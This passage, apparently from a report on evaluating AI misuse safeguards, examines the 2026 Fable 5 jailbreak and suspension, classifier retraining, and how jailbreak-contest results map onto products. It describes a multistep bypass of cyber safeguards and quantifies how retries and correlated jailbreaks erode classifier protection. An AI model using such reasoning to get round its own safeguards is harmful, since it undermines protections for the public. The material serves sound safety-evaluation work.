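Anthropic left the demo's classifiers unchanged so that entrants could look for weaknesses in one particular set. The protection that quick updates give a real product depends on how soon the developer learns of an attack and how long a repair takes. Claude Fable 5 is a public example, although for cybersecurity rather than biology or chemistry.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
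|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and gives selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a retrained classifier |
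| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It was an export control that covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all its customers.

#### How serious the bypass was

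Officials treated the bypass as a threat to national security. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused.

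Another official gave a broader reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios). By that reasoning, even a narrow bypass could justify a suspension, because the concern was what Fable 5 might do to systems that weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the order gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

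The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order, and the public accounts don't settle it. Sacks said Anthropic had turned down a request. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic's view of the severity. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon research after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, reported in CyberScoop, the researchers asked Claude models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed "a multistep and manual process" to get scripts that could test the repairs. More than 100 security experts and executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According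 to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they agreed with Anthropic that other models could find the same kinds of flaws. Many of the signatories use such models in their work and had an interest in getting Fable 5 back.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

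- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first three. The fourth is harder to judge. Amazon's researchers are specialists, which suggests a low score, but they had a working bypass within three days of the public launch. A rating also covers only the demonstrated attack, and officials may have worried about what other people could build from it.

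The government doesn't appear to have published a technical assessment of its own. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In a letter to Anthropic, he said the company had agreed to look for security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick didn't explain in either statement how serious officials now think the bypass was.

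#### What the retrained classifier blocks

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tests behind its figure of over 99% for blocking the Amazon technique. A developer that saw no failures at all would need about 300 independent tests to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05.

A persistent attacker can also get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the information the model provides in these rare cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

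The 99% applies to a technique Anthropic already knew and had trained the classifier to stop. Like the replay of old bounty prompts, it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against a new technique. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they found both versions extraordinarily strong. That is better evidence than a test of one technique, but the company's summary includes no numbers.

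Anthropic hasn't said how many additional harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, so her first claim was too strong, but the second seems to have been right, at least for people whose ordinary programming now triggers the classifier.

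The invented classifier from the threshold comparison shows why a repair can be expensive. At a threshold of 2.67, it wrongly blocked 0.38% of harmless requests and caught only 25% of attacks after a rewording had lowered their average score from 3 to 2. If the developer caught 99% of the reworded attacks by changing the threshold alone, the new settings would be

threshold = 2 − 2.33 = −0.33

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(−0.33) ≈ 63%.

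Few people would use a product that refused 63% of harmless requests. The developer could instead retrain the classifier until the reworded attacks scored about 5 on average, so that the old threshold would catch 99% of them. If harmless requests kept their old scores, the classifier would refuse no more of them than before. But training it to recognise an attack that looks like ordinary debugging will probably also raise the scores of some real debugging requests, which is consistent with Anthropic's experience.

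#### How quick the repair was

Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the suspension. Customers couldn't use Fable 5 in the meantime, so the case doesn't show how long a weakness would have gone unfixed in a live product. Anthropic might have worked faster if the model had still been available, or it might have needed the same time while attackers used the bypass. It spent some of the 18 days in discussions with the government and hasn't said how long the retraining took.

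The case also doesn't show that Anthropic would have noticed the attack by itself. Public accounts credit the discovery to Amazon's researchers, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says they reportedly told Anthropic first. A criminal would have told nobody, so the repair could have begun only after Anthropic's monitors or someone else found the problem.

Since then, Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. These steps should shorten the delay after a report arrives, but they help less with attacks that nobody reports.

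#### Test results from before the repair

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June. On 1 July, Anthropic replaced the classifiers they had tested.

The old results still provide some evidence about the new version, because Anthropic kept the same guarded model and the same general approach. But retraining changes the scores of many requests, including ones unrelated to the attack it was meant to stop. The new classifier could miss an attack that the old one caught, and only new tests would reveal it. The launch figure for harmless use, under 5% of sessions affected, is also out of date, since the new classifier flags more coding requests.

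## Turn a challenge result into a claim about the product, or design a challenge that matches it

Whether a contest result applies to a product depends on which was easier to attack. If the contest was easier and contestants found no jailbreak, the product should hold up at least as well. If the contest was harder and they found one, the product probably has the same weakness. The other combinations show much less, because a harder contest can hide weaknesses that customers will encounter, and an easier one can produce attacks that would fail against the product.

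Most contests are easier in some ways and harder in others, so a reader has to check the differences one at a time:

1. Name the guarded model, the classifier version, the topics and the dates.
2. State the result with its uncertainty, the effort behind it and the pass mark.
3. Compare the thresholds through their refusal rates, on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions in the protected subjects.
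4. Check that the developer can afford to run the same classifiers on every request.
5. List the advantages contestants had, such as feedback and freedom from bans, and the ones they lacked.
6. Check which apps and interfaces the contest covered, and what the developer has changed since.
7. Write the narrowest claim that survives. Anything the developer hasn't published becomes a condition or drops out.

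### The procedure applied to Anthropic's 2026 system

The contest questions concerned CBRN weapons. The production-grade system that Cunningham and colleagues describe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe works only with that model's activations, so the contest result doesn't carry over to later models such as Fable 5.1.

Contestants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, and one attack worked on more than five of the eight questions. A count of zero still leaves room for a fairly high discovery rate. If contestants found a universal jailbreak once every *h* hours on average, the chance of finding none would be

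e^(−1,736 / *h*), which is 5% when *h* ≈ 580.

The result therefore supports a claim of "more than 580 hours on average" with 95% confidence, if the estimate of hours is right and each hour was equally likely to produce a discovery. That is between 14 and 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

It is less certain that the bounty and the shadow deployment used the same thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues present the two as tests of one system, which implies that the thresholds were the same, but they don't say so. The 0.05% flag rate is low enough for a product, but they give no rate for chemistry or biology questions, so the claim can't cover how well the system serves scientists.

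The classifiers add only about 1% to the compute for Opus 4.0 traffic, so compute is not an obstacle. But the shadow deployment blocked nothing, so the claim applies only where Anthropic enforces the classifiers' decisions.

Contestants could trigger as many blocks as they liked, and they had sample questions with rubrics. They also worked for modest average pay and needed one strategy for every question. Experts with automated tools had broken the earlier cascade from outside the bounty, so the claim has to specify what kind of people attacked. Contestants used the API, which leaves the Claude apps and other companies' cloud platforms untested. The surviving claim is:

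In a bug bounty on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic's production-grade classifiers, contestants using the API spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for jailbreaks. They found no single strategy that got the model to answer all eight CBRN questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, though one strategy got answers to more than five. Where Anthropic enforces the same classifiers at the same thresholds on Sonnet 4.5's API, people with similar skills, tools and rewards would probably need more than 580 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak.

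This claim is much narrower than "Claude resists universal jailbreaks", which omits the model, the interface and the attackers. Anthropic could broaden the claim without running another challenge by confirming that the thresholds matched, publishing refusal rates for chemists and biologists, and stating which products still use this version.

### Which differences help the attacker

| Difference in the contest | For the attacker, the contest is | Is the size known? |
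|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Harder | Only if the developer reruns blocked attacks at the product's setting |
| Larger classifier | Usually harder | Rarely, though replayed attacks give a partial answer |
| No bans or rate limits | Easier | No, it depends on the ban rule and on how easily people get new accounts |
| Grader feedback and sample rubrics | Easier | No, nobody has published a comparison |
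| Classifiers that stay fixed | Easier | No, and Fable 5's repair in at most 18 days is a single case |
| A deadline | Harder | Partly: all four full successes in the 2025 demo came in its last two days |
| Modest prizes and screened entrants | Harder | No |
| One strategy for all questions | Harder | No, but results for each question would help |
| Only one app or interface | Harder or easier | No, each one needs its own test |
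| Questions unlike a real attacker's | Harder or easier | No, but in 2024 the number of successful reports per question ranged from four to over 30 |

We can't assume that differences of unknown size cancel out. Suppose the true average for the 2026 contestants was 580 hours. If bans tripled the time an attacker needed and a skilled team worked five times as fast, that team would need about 350 hours against the product. If bans multiplied the time by ten and the team worked only twice as fast, it would need 2,900 hours. Nobody has published figures that would rule out either case.

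### Anthropic's step model

Even a contest that matches the product measures only the answers people obtain, and a risk estimate also needs the chance that someone could use them. Sharma and colleagues connect the two in the step model described earlier, which gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise a partial one. They assume that the attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail, so

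chance of completing a step = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all ten steps is 0.77^10, or about 7.3%, with safeguards and 0.95^10, or about 60%, without them. The 0.6% given earlier (0.6^10) is the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row. The chance of completing the process is higher because a partial answer is sometimes enough.

The effect grows quickly with the number of steps. For 50 steps, the formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues, who sampled from the model, report a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000.

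Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent, but one jailbreak may work for many of them. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak that works at every step and otherwise gets only partial answers throughout. The safeguards then reduce the chance of success by a factor of about 1.7, whether the process has 10 steps or 50.

Retries matter almost as much. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts can probably recover from some errors by asking more questions. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps under three assumptions.

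| Assumption | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 7.3% | 60% | 8 times |
| One jailbreak gives detailed answers at every step or at none | 36% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Independent steps, one retry after a failure | 58% | 98% | 1.7 times |

The last row assumes that the attacker notices each failure, which a novice may not, and that the retry is a fresh attempt with the same odds.

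Steps also differ in difficulty, which can lower the attacker's chances. Suppose the process consisted of the ten contest questions, and the attacker had detailed answers to the six questions for which the best contestant obtained them and partial answers to the other four. The chance of success would be 0.95^6 × 0.5^4, or about 4.6%, a little below the model's 7.3%.

The 60% is also a contest result and needs the same checks as any other. Sharma and colleagues think it overstates what attackers can do, because it reflects only the best participant. But that participant attacked the strict 2024 prototype and might have done better against a product with a looser threshold.

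### A safety case based on attackers' time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. Their model uses seven inputs to measure how much time the safeguards add to an attack and to estimate how many attackers would give up as a result.

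| Input | Symbol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | *a* | Expert estimates |
| Expected damage from a successful attempt | *D* | Expert estimates |
| How long attackers are willing to keep trying | *f*(*t*) | Expert estimates |
| Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | *N*(*t*) | Expert estimates |
| The same chance with an unguarded assistant | *U*(*t*) | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
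| Requests an attacker makes per day when nothing blocks them | *Q* | Experts, using the same tests |
| Extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | *E*(*r*) | Red-teaming |

The output is the expected harm per year that the guarded assistant adds. If *G*(*t*) is the chance of success with the guarded assistant, then

added harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*G*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

*G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*).

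The second equation means that an attacker with *r* answers has the same chance of success as with an unguarded assistant, but gets there *E*(*r*) later. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the unguarded curve *U*, apparently a misprint for *N*.)

In an invented example, attackers make five attempts a year, and those who last long enough succeed 10% of the time. An attacker needs 60 answers, which takes 30 days at two requests a day, and the safeguards add 45 days.

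| | Days needed | Attackers who would persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Guarded assistant | 75 | 10% | 0.05 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.19 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.04, so the safeguards remove about 79% of the added risk. But if 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, would persist for 75 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.09, more than twice as much. No contest can measure that percentage, because it depends on people who don't enter contests. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

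#### Bans and response time

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so in its safety case the developer tests some separately and combines the results. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have closed their accounts and adds a time penalty to their scores instead of banning them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use.

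Once the product is live, the hypothetical developer keeps testing it and allows itself one month to respond if the estimated risk rises towards the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. The argument depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help, so it fails if a few answers over a few days are enough to cause serious harm.

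#### What a contest has to supply

The safety case requires the safeguards in the test to be no stronger than those in the product, apart from any that the developer tests separately. Anthropic's 2024 prototype would fail this condition because of its strict threshold.

The model also needs a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered. Cunningham and colleagues publish the time taken to find high-risk vulnerabilities but no such curves. Anthropic may be able to draw rough curves from the attack records participants had to keep.

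### Design a challenge closer to the product

An organiser can avoid much of this conversion by designing the challenge to match the product. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. The next step is to list the safeguards planned for the deployed system, including those that control access and those that keep the defences effective over time. A contest meant to represent novices needs different rules from one meant to represent a skilled team, so the organiser has to decide which attackers to represent before recruiting anyone.

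#### Production thresholds and a harmless-traffic test

The challenge should use the classifier thresholds planned for the product, fixed before the challenge begins. During the same weeks, the developer can run an identical copy of the classifier in shadow mode on live traffic. The developer would then have a security result and a refusal rate for the same system over the same period, which no public report has clearly provided.

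Live traffic contains few specialist questions, so the organiser also needs volunteers from the protected fields. If 55 chemists and biologists each brought 20 harmless questions from their own work, the organiser would have the 1,100 questions required by the earlier calculation. Paying each person an assumed $100 would cost $5,500, less than a sixth of a $35,000 top prize. Questions from one person tend to resemble each other, so a careful organiser would recruit more than 55 people.

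*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, also recommends publishing false-positive rates on benign prompts along with results for each category of biological risk. It recommends assessing each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

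The main drawback of realistic thresholds is that more attacks will succeed. The developer pays out more prizes, has more dangerous text to store and review, and may have to delay a launch. It also gives up the chance to announce an impressive result from a classifier too strict for anyone to use.

#### The production serving path

Contestants should reach the model through the same software as customers, so that the contest also tests for faults like the 128-token leak in 2024.

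Testing several interfaces leaves fewer hours for each. If contestants had split the 1,736 hours equally between a chat app, an API and a coding tool and found no universal jailbreak, the lower limit for each would be about 193 hours instead of 580. It would take less effort to run the main contest on one interface and replay the best attacks on the others. This would find many faults in the code that stops an answer, but it could miss attacks that need a feature only one product has.

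Using the real serving path also sends harmful answers through ordinary systems and logs. The developer has to mark contest accounts so that its investigators don't mistake them for real threats, and then check that the marking doesn't change which classifiers run.

#### Simulated bans and patches

Clymer and colleagues expect red-teamers under constant bans to spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results more volatile. Instead of banning contestants, the organiser can log when the product's ban rule would have closed each account and add the time needed to replace the account.

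In the earlier example, a contestant who attacked for 30 hours with 5% of queries flagged would have lost 17 accounts. If each replacement took three hours, the attack would have taken 81 hours. If each took two days because of identity checks, the replacements alone would have taken 34 days.

Contestants need to know about the penalty, or they will have no reason to avoid flags as a real attacker would. But if the organiser tells them the exact rule, they will learn how many flags they can safely trigger, and the information may leak. The organiser can reduce this risk by announcing each simulated closure without explaining it. Testing separately how people replace accounts means paying for a second team. Applying the same rule to the shadow traffic costs much less, and shows how many ordinary customers it would ban.

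Patching needs a similar adjustment. In the example safety case, the developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours. A contestant with a new jailbreak could ask the model every question before the next update, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore update the test system every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the patches, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different red-teamers. With frequent updates, contestants attack many versions of the system, so the organiser has to record which version each attack defeated.

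#### Groups with and without feedback

The organiser can measure how much a grader helps by randomly assigning contestants to a group that sees grades or a group that doesn't. Clymer and colleagues describe a still more realistic version for novices, in which contestants don't know what the right answer contains and are penalised heavily for each wrong submission. The penalty reflects the time a novice would lose by following bad instructions. This design works poorly if contestants already know the answers or can look them up, which is likely when the organiser uses safe substitutes for the dangerous questions.

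Randomly assigning contestants to groups requires many people. Suppose 10% of contestants with feedback and 3% of those without it get past the safeguards on most questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 190 active people in each group, or 380 in total. Anthropic's 2024 bounty had 183. Comparing the average number of questions answered would probably need fewer people, because every contestant's score adds information. Universal jailbreaks are too rare to compare directly between groups.

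The group without feedback will also find the contest more frustrating, and some members may quit. If the organiser pays them for their time, fewer will leave, but the cost will rise again.

#### A published configuration sheet

*A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for publishing test conditions in a standard form. The standard, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks. A similar form for jailbreak contests could have these entries.

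| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| System | Guarded model, classifier version, dates and any changes during the contest |
| Rules | Topics the classifier covers, and any differences from the product |
| Refusals | Rates per query and per user on live traffic, and rates for harmless questions in each protected subject |
| Cost | Added compute, with the baseline |
| Access | App or interface, tools and file uploads, and whether the serving software matches the product's |
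| Accounts | Simulated closures before each successful attack and during its use |
| Help and rewards | Feedback, sample questions, information about the safeguards, and prizes |
| Effort | People, hours and queries, including people who triggered few refusals |
| Results | Questions answered by each attack at half and full detail, with the time taken |
| Current status | Products that still use this configuration, and the date of the next test |

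Some of this information could help attackers or competitors. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers needn't share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved. A developer could publish refusal rates and let an outside evaluator confirm that the challenge's thresholds and ban rule match the product's. The evaluator would need access to both systems, and arranging that takes staff time and some trust.

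The status entry will go out of date first. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors report that AI developers update safeguards on their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Outsiders therefore can't predict when a sheet will stop describing the product, so the developer would have to commit to revising the sheet whenever it retrains a classifier or changes a threshold.
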